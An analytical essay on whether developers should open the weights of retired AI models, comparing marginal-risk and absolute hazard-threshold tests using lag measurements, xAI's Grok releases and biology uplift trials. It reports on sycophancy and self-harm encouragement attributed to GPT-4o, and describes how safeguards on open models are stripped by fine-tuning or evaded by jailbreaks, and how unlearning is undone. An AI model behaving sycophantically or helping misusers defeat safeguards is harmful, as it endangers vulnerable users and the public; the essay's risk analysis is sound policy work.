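# Relative capability lag and absolute hazard thresholds as grounds for opening older AI models

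## What the dispute over opening older models is about

When an AI company replaces a model with a better one, it has to decide what to do with the old model's files. It can keep selling access to the model, switch it off and either store or delete the files, or publish the files so that anyone can download and run the model.

People disagree about whether developers should publish their older models. Supporters often argue that one more release changes little, because newer models do everything the old one does and do it better, or because other developers have already published something just as good. Opponents think these comparisons are irrelevant. They argue that a model that can help a person make a biological weapon can still do so after its developer has moved on to newer models, and that the developer should withhold it for that reason alone.

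OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model release notes*, and now faces a public campaign to open the model. A petition called *Save GPT-4o* asks for its release as a "legacy model" under a non-commercial research licence, and another, *Open Source GPT-4o*, cites xAI's publication of old Grok models as a precedent. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), found 472 signatures on the research-licence petition in October, compared with almost 24,000 on an older one that asked OpenAI only to keep the model available. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group made a more precise request, for the March 2025 version under a permissive licence. It argued that OpenAI's own safety report of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. OpenAI had not replied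 by mid-October.

### What publishing the weights changes

The released files contain the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the resulting model for the price of the hardware to run it. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source". Recipients can run and alter the model, but they could not rebuild it from scratch.

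Developers of commercial models usually keep the weights and let users send requests through an app or an API, a channel by which other software can query the model. This lets the developer put filters between the user and the model, watch for abuse and ban the accounts responsible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable. After that point, the developer can no longer update its filters, revoke access or shut the whole system down.

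Nobody can take back a model once its weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model in August 2025, the company could not have fixed it this way. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere.

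Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never reverse that decision. Waiting preserves this option only if the developer keeps the weights, because deleting them is also irreversible. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring the models back. The GPT-4o coalition wants a similar promise from OpenAI as a fallback.

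Users can also remove the safeguards on a published model. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are separate from the model, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, which further training can undo. Casper and colleagues hold that this can be done to any model with enough effort, so protective techniques can at best make removal onerous. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download, so not every misuser needs the skill to remove them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still finds easily disabled safeguards useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Users also find prompts that get round the refusals of closed models, but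 the developer can patch those weaknesses. The relevant measure of a published model's ability is its worst-case capability, meaning what a capable adversary could get from it after modifying it.

Despite all this, never publishing a model also has drawbacks. Researchers lose access to the model once it is retired and can no longer compare it with its successors, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Model deprecations*. Outsiders who hold the weights can inspect a model's internals and check its developer's claims. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the most capable of its day. Openness may also spread power, as Mark Zuckerberg argued when he announced that Meta would publish its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta to release new AI model's weights*. But releasing a model can also reduce competition.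 Willison (2026) reproduces a 2022 email in which OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 partly because it would discourage rivals. Some people also want openness so that a model they valued is preserved.

### The two tests

The relative test allows a developer to publish a model if the release would not make the world much riskier than it would otherwise be. The absolute test allows publication if the model's worst-case dangerous ability falls below a fixed level, whatever other models can do.

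A little notation keeps them apart. Let A stand for everything already available to a would-be misuser, m for the model up for release, and R for risk, the harm to expect given what is available. The relative test is then:

R(A with m) − R(A) is small

Let D(m) be the worst-case dangerous ability of m in some field, such as biology, and H the fixed level. The absolute test is:

D(m) < H

The difference in the relative test is the marginal risk of the release, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. The formula does not specify how small this risk must be to pass the test, so somebody has to choose a limit. Somebody also has to choose H, the absolute hazard threshold.

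Only the relative test depends on A, so its verdict on a model can change even if the model doesn't. A grows each time another developer publishes a strong model, and a release that would have added a good deal of risk in January may add almost none by December. The absolute verdict changes only if somebody revises H or gets more capability out of the model than earlier testers did.

Neither formula includes the model's age. A company that defends a release by its capability lag (the time by which the model trails the frontier) is using age as a stand-in for low marginal risk. Whether age is a good stand-in depends on what A contains, because a better model behind its developer's filters is less useful to a misuser than a better model that anyone can download.

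D(m) does not fall as a model ages, either. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Newer models have since overtaken those models, but the doubt about them remains, and publishing their weights would let people remove the safeguards.

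The GPT-4o coalition makes an absolute argument that OpenAI should open the model because OpenAI rated its risk low. A risk rating is the right kind of evidence for the absolute test, but this one dates from August 2024, and the coalition wants the March 2025 version. A rating would also have to cover what people could make of the model by retraining it.

### Where the tests agree and where they conflict

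Here, an existing open model "matches" m if a misuser could get the same dangerous help from it at least as well as from m. This gives four cases.

| | An existing open model matches m | No existing open model matches m |
|---|---|---|
| **m is below H** | Relative test: publish. Absolute test: publish. The tests agree. | Relative test: may require holding back. Absolute test: publish. The tests can conflict. |
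| **m is above H** | Relative test: publish. Absolute test: hold back. The tests conflict. | Relative test: hold back. Absolute test: hold back. The tests agree. |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b illustrates the case of a model that is below H and already matched, although it was new when the company published it. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned versions of it and reported that they did not reach the company's high capability thresholds. Zhang reports that on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. Even so, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, so the marginal risk was small but not zero.

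Opening a model fails both tests if the model is above the hazard threshold H and no open model can match it. Publishing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 would have failed both. Anthropic kept Mythos from public release because of its hacking ability, and nothing comparable was available to download.

How much conflict there is over releasing a model below H that no open model matches depends on what R covers. If R covers only the catastrophes for which the developer set H, a model well below H should add little risk, and the disagreement mostly disappears. If R also covers more ordinary harms, the disagreement can be sharp. The Tech Justice Law Project (2026), which has brought lawsuits against OpenAI, alleges that GPT-4o harmed scores of people, persuading some young people that suicide was the answer and leading adults to lose touch with reality. Low ratings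 for hacking and biology are irrelevant to those alleged harms. The people who want GPT-4o back say they want it because nothing else talks the way it does. If they are right, no open model matches it in the trait that probably matters most to the lawsuits, and publishing it would add a risk that A does not yet include.

The hardest case is a model above the hazard threshold H that an existing open model already matches. The relative test lets the company publish it, because anyone who wants the dangerous help can already download it elsewhere, so withholding the model protects almost nobody. The absolute test forbids publication because the model can help cause severe harm and people will remove its safeguards, and another developer's release changes neither fact.

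Such a case can arise only if some developer has released an open model above H, whether by ignoring the threshold, setting a higher one, or misjudging the model. A company that then releases its own model on relative grounds is letting the least careful or least lucky developer set its standard. If it refuses, it gives up the benefits of release to follow a rule that others have already broken, and doing so may add almost no protection.

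The benefits lost by keeping m closed are also easy to overstate, because the comparison with open models applies to benefits as well as risks. If an open model already matches m in both general and dangerous abilities, outside researchers and small firms have most of what m would give them. The remaining benefits are specific to m, namely its use in comparative studies and its value to users who are fond of it. A company can provide part of these without publishing the model. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but 量子位 notes that paying users can still talk to it.

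Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Beijing-based developer Z.AI and the governance organisation Concordia AI, try to apply both tests. They require only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, when a release is well below the closed frontier, but would suspend any release that crosses a red line, their term for an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biology or hacking. This combination works while the red lines are near the frontier. Once the frontier is well past them, a model can be far behind it and still cross a red line, and a simplified evaluation is poorly suited to detecting this.

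## How far behind the frontier a model is, and behind whom

Someone who calls a model old may mean that its maker has since released a better one, that the best closed models from any company are better, or that anyone can already download an open model at least as good. A retired model is usually old in the first two senses. But people who want to misuse a model cannot download those better models, so the marginal risk of publishing the old one depends much more on whether an open model already matches it.

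In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was six months old and trailed a newer Anthropic model, but no open model matched it at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report scores on an index of cybersecurity ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 171, Mythos Preview had 165, and the best open model, GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, had 160. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview that month because it was old, it would have given everyone a stronger hacking tool than any they could already download. Publishing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 162, would have done the same by a smaller margin. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

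That position probably lasted only weeks. In November the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On three simulated attack networks, it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos Preview now very likely had an open match, although it had not itself changed.

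### How researchers measure lag

Researchers usually convert a gap in scores into a time lag by comparing when models reached a given score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from a composite index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

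Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Lag rises by a day every day and drops when a stronger open model appears, so a figure taken on release day makes open models look closer to the frontier than an average over the year does. Epoch AI reports such an average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to late May 2026, the best open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months and 7 points.

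The lag was longer for cybersecurity alone, at six to seven months as of October 2026. Barry calculated this in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by comparing GLM-5.3 with older closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The lag would have been shorter if measured on the day GLM-5.3 was released, because it was out by mid-September, less than five months after GPT-5.5.

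A 2026 comparison measured how far open models lag closed ones on 17 benchmarks, without combining them into a composite index. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model reaching a given score, such as 50%, and the first open model reaching it. Across about 110 of these gaps, open models were roughly four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private ones.

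The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers train on public questions or close variants of them, intentionally or not. An open model can then score as well as an old closed model on public tests but do worse on unpublished tasks. This error is dangerous for a company deciding whether to open the closed model, because the company could wrongly conclude that an open model already matches it. Private tests may produce a smaller error in the other direction. Testers often use outside hosting firms to keep the questions secret, and a poorly configured host can make an open model look weaker than it is.

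### Why the figures differ

The same model's measured lag can double depending on the test. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index from Artificial Analysis. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own general and cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

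| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembles | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

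We can't tell from an average lag whether the lag in a dangerous field is longer or shorter. CAISI's results put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, but Epoch AI's figures for open models in 2026 show the opposite. In biology, the lag may at times have been close to zero. gpt-oss-120b nearly equalled OpenAI's leading closed model on the August 2025 test, and according to Zhang, the best open and closed models on that test were within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance.

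A company's waiting period may be long enough for open models to catch up in one field but not in another. Suppose the company opens a model that was at the closed frontier L months ago, and open models trail the frontier by K months in some field. An open model matches it in that field only if L is at least K. Raschka puts K at three months for general ability, and Barry puts it at six to seven for cybersecurity. On those figures, a former frontier model opened at the age of five months would have an open match in general ability but would still be the best hacking model anyone could download.

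The measured lag also depends on how much computing each model is allowed to use. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. Open models can also give an attacker more attempts for the same money. AISI found that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, a ratio of roughly seventy to one. V4-Pro got less far per attempt, but a lag measured at equal token budgets overstates the disadvantage for an attacker with little money. Hardware limits can increase that disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding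 from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead points towards a narrowing gap. It uses data from the evaluator METR to put the lag at about 4.4 months, and reports that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

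*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how easily one index can mislead. On Artificial Analysis's headline index, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a linear fit put it at zero on December 3, 2026. But averaged over 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the lag had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index from the same firm.

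All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the real frontier than measured. For example, Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's o3 to December 2024 and the release of the version it tested to April 2025, almost four months later. However, a longer lag behind private models doesn't make an old model safer to open. Misusers can't access a model that exists only inside a company, so its existence doesn't reduce what they would gain from the old one.

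### A lag rule delays dangerous releases but never forbids them

Consider the simplest rule based on lag: open every frontier model L months after it appears. Let F(s) be the worst-case dangerous ability of the best model at time s. The ability that the rule makes available for download at time s is then:

O(s) = F(s − L)

Suppose the frontier crosses the absolute hazard threshold H at time t, so that F(t) = H. Putting t + L into the rule gives:

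O(t + L) = F(t) = H

The public can therefore download a model at the threshold H exactly L months after the frontier reaches it. H does not appear in the rule, so changing H, like lengthening L, only changes when the rule opens a model that dangerous. Under a pure lag rule, models above H stay closed for good only if the frontier never reaches H. The same holds for a company that trails the frontier, with t as the date its own best model crosses H.

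With a twelve-month wait, for example, Anthropic would have to publish Mythos Preview in April 2027. The public would then have the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict the model, and users could remove its safeguards.

A defender of the rule could reply that other developers will have published equally dangerous models by then. That may be true, but then the availability of those models justifies the release, and the company could have checked for them without counting months. The reply also fails if all developers adopt the rule, because nobody would open a model above H before t + L, and the first to do so could not point to an equally dangerous model that was already open.

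A better defence of a pure lag rule is that the hazard threshold H may rise, because a given ability does less damage once defenders have had time to prepare. But then release should depend on whether defenders have prepared, and a pure lag rule opens the model on schedule whether or not they have.

Much the same happened in 2026 without anyone applying such a rule. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch AI's researchers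 also found serious hacking ability in GLM-5.3. They report that it turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 did this while six to seven months behind the closed frontier and five index points below Mythos Preview. Building a working attack requires a threshold level of capability, and a model can reach it without catching up with the models that reached it earlier.

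Faster progress makes a fixed waiting period stand for a larger difference in ability. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every T months, then over L months it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

In hacking, the Lyptus study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A six-month wait means growth by a factor of about 1.5 at the slower pace and 2.1 at the faster one. The factor is also about 2.1 at the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla finds for closed models on METR's tasks.

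So a company can truthfully say that a six-month-old model is further behind the frontier than one used to be, although the model is no less dangerous. The public also gets a bigger jump in ability with each scheduled release when progress is faster. A company could instead set the gap in ability, and open a model once the frontier can handle tasks twice as long as that model can. The wait would then shrink as progress sped up, from 9.8 months at the slowest of these paces to 5.5 months at the fastest.

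### xAI's Grok releases

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the clearest example of a developer that opens its models by generation. It published the weights of Grok 1 in 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already its flagship. Musk announced the second release in a short post that described Grok 2.5 as the company's best model of 2024. The post included no results from tests of dangerous abilities and no comparison with models that people could already download. Musk also promised to open Grok 3 in about six months and, as under a pure lag rule, attached no safety condition.

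A comparison with open models would have helped Musk's case. Epoch AI's index gives a score of 131 to the December 2024 version of Grok 2, which is probably the model that Musk called Grok 2.5. In August 2025, Grok 4 was at 147 and GPT-5, the best closed model, was at 150. Among open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, published that July, scored 146, and gpt-oss-120b scored 141. DeepSeek-V3, downloadable since December 2024, was also slightly ahead of Grok 2.5, at 133. Since Grok 2.5 was behind both closed and open models on this general index, its release probably added little to what a misuser could do. However, the index does not isolate biology or hacking, and it cannot show whether any of these models was below an absolute hazard threshold.

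When xAI announced Grok 3 as its newest flagship in February 2025, an open model already matched it on general ability. Grok 3 scored 139, and DeepSeek's R1, published about four weeks earlier, scored 140, a difference well within the margin of error. Waiting a year to publish Grok 3 would therefore have made little difference to its marginal risk. By February 2026, when the six months Musk had allowed ended, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 had reached 148.

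Counting in generations did no harm with Grok 2.5 because xAI's models were well behind the best open ones by the time it opened them. It might do harm at the company's newer pace. According to TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*, Musk said in June 2026 that SpaceX planned to release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that the flagship was Grok 4.6 by August. xAI had released two newer generations, Grok 3 and Grok 4, before it opened Grok 2.5. If the company released a new generation every month and again waited for two successors, it would open each model after two months, which is less than the three months by which Raschka found the best open model trailing the closed frontier. A Grok model that was at the frontier when it launched could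 then be two generations old and still become the most capable model anyone can download.

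## Absolute hazard thresholds and how they apply to open weights

A company that only counts how many months or generations an old model lags behind can open it without finding out what it can do. To apply the absolute test, the company has to define the hazard threshold H in words that its testers can use, and then find out whether the model reaches it.

### Two thresholds in use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for known weapons, called CB-1. A model crosses it if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject counts as a basic background. The next threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead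 of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level in biology and chemistry. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

Both companies apply these thresholds to what a model could do without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body both belong to, separates this assessment from the later decision on whether safeguards make the model acceptable to deploy. A closed model can therefore cross the threshold and still go on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Fable is available to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards,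 while organisations must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

### How testers decide whether a model has crossed

Nobody can test either threshold directly, because that would mean having people build a weapon. Testers use stand-ins, the cheapest of which are exams. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) notes that it remained unclear whether AI could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

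Researchers try to answer that with human uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 novices to work on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets the experts had answered. The models often did better on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

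Results from a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

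Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

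One explanation for the weak result is a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and that text conveys badly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another: the models often gave wrong advice. They read the transcripts and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 out of 29 is a success rate of 41%. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

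The article can't establish whether the people with the wrong pieces would have failed at the bench anyway, but its finding makes it unsafe to apply the 2025 result to newer models. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Both articles come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

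The thresholds also concern people who know more than a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this larger gain in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

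*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which experts planned a piece of virology work. Plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Since the newer Opus did worse than the older one, the trial is probably too noisy to rank models of similar ability.

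### The comparison inside an absolute threshold

Uplift is always uplift over something, so an absolute threshold contains a comparison as well. Let P(X) be the chance that a person with a given background completes a harmful task using the tools X, and let B be the tools that the comparison group has. One way to express the dangerous ability of a model m is then:

D(m) = P(B with m) / P(B)

A hazard threshold is absolute if testers compare the model with a baseline fixed at some date. If they compare it with everything available when the model comes out, the measure is relative.

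Suppose a novice with the tools of 2023 has a 1% chance of completing some task, and a new model, m, raises it to 3%, so D(m) is 3. Two years later, other developers have published models that also give the novice a 3% chance, and adding m to them doesn't help. The ratio has fallen to 1 relative to everything now available, but it is still 3 relative to the tools of 2023.

Anthropic measures CB-2 against a fixed baseline. The team must be able to do what would "otherwise" require a rare specialist, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The definition of CB-1 has no such footnote, although the Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assesses a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. OpenAI's definition of High uses a 2021 baseline.

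If a hazard threshold compares a model with what is available elsewhere but sets no date for the comparison, the baseline can change. In a post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the actor could not find anywhere else. Another developer could shift that baseline by publishing an equally capable model.

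The choice of comparison group also determines which test a trial can inform. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some used Beam, Reflection's new open-weight model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model from Moonshot. This comparison suits Reflection's aim of measuring Beam's marginal risk, though the trial was too small for statistical significance. It could not have shown where Beam stands relative to an absolute threshold, because the two groups might have done equally well even if both models were far above H.

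A frozen baseline is also hard to recreate. Hong and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet of 2025 but blocked AI models, including the 2023 chatbots that Anthropic's footnote allows. If those chatbots helped at all, the trial overstates uplift as Anthropic defines it. Zhang and colleagues had to tell people to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, testers will find it harder to assemble a comparison group whose tools resemble those of 2023.

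### Why the same threshold is stricter for open weights

Above CB-1, Anthropic relies on classifiers that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft. Publishing the weights would defeat all of these. Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong case that theft of the weights would not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Publication would give everyone the same access as a thief. Crossing H therefore usually rules out an open release, whereas the developer of a closed model must add safeguards.

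Measurement changes too. A developer can judge a closed model as customers will meet it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer must judge an open one by its worst-case capability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Let s(m) be the ability that testers measure in the model as released, and g(m) the extra ability that appears once someone removes the safeguards and retrains the model for harm. The absolute test then becomes:

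s(m) + g(m) < H

or, rearranged:

s(m) < H − g(m)

An open model therefore reaches the threshold when its measured ability is g(m) below H. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. If so, the largest old flagship models need the biggest allowance.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower as-released ability than a closed one, and missing safeguards are not their only reason. They consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse even if the model's ability stays the same, because the developer no longer controls where the model runs or who uses it.

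This argument is persuasive as long as it doesn't count the same danger twice. H already describes a model without safeguards, so a developer that has measured worst-case capability has accounted for their removal. The developer still loses monitoring and recall, which justifies a further margin because any mistake is permanent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic noticed and blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic would not have seen this use if the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own computers. Tse and colleagues do not put a number on the margin, and they accept that it could shrink if the wider community proves good at finding and countering threats.

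To open an old closed model, the developer will usually need new tests. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the release mode changes, such as from an API to a download. The developer also has fewer remedies than it would with a new model. Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences for open weights, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired, but it is too late to do this for a model that has already been trained. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, are much weaker, and attackers have broken leading ones by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

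GPT-4o is better placed than most models in this respect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological material from the training data of its open models. This strengthens the case for opening GPT-4o, but it can't replace a worst-case test.

### Old models above the threshold

Some superseded models appear to fail the absolute test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the known-weapons threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. According to Zhang and colleagues, that decision rested partly on internal trials in which the model gave novices notable help with plans to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology, also as a precaution. Both companies have since released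 more capable models, so both older models would be candidates for opening under a rule based on age.

Anthropic's later flagships have stayed above the same threshold. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1 too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2.

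Mythos 5 was therefore out of date within three months. As new flagships replace old ones, the stock of old closed models includes more that were above CB-1 from the start. For a company in Anthropic's position, the absolute test rules out flagships released after roughly the date when its flagships reached the threshold, though earlier ones may pass.

Opus 4 may not be above the threshold, since "not ruled out" is a weaker finding than "crossed". Hong and colleagues ran their trial on the leading models of summer 2025, which were of Opus 4's generation. Someone who wanted Anthropic to open Opus 4 could fairly point out that people with those models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people without them.

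I expect Anthropic to reply that the trial measured what beginners got out of the models in 2025, which is less than the models' worst-case capability.

 

Zhang and colleagues found that novices often failed to elicit the information the models could provide. A misuser can now also run an old model with better software than existed when the model was new. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such software, which lets a model plan and use other tools, can make a system more capable than the model alone.

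### Vague wording and weak measurements

Critics object that nobody can tell where these thresholds lie, because "significantly help" has no number attached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its November flagship had not reached CB-2, but complains that the company never explains what result would have changed its mind. In the trial that Anthropic reported, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had to weigh these results by judgement. Mowshowitz thinks that this usually produces good decisions, but doubts that it will catch a sudden jump in advance.

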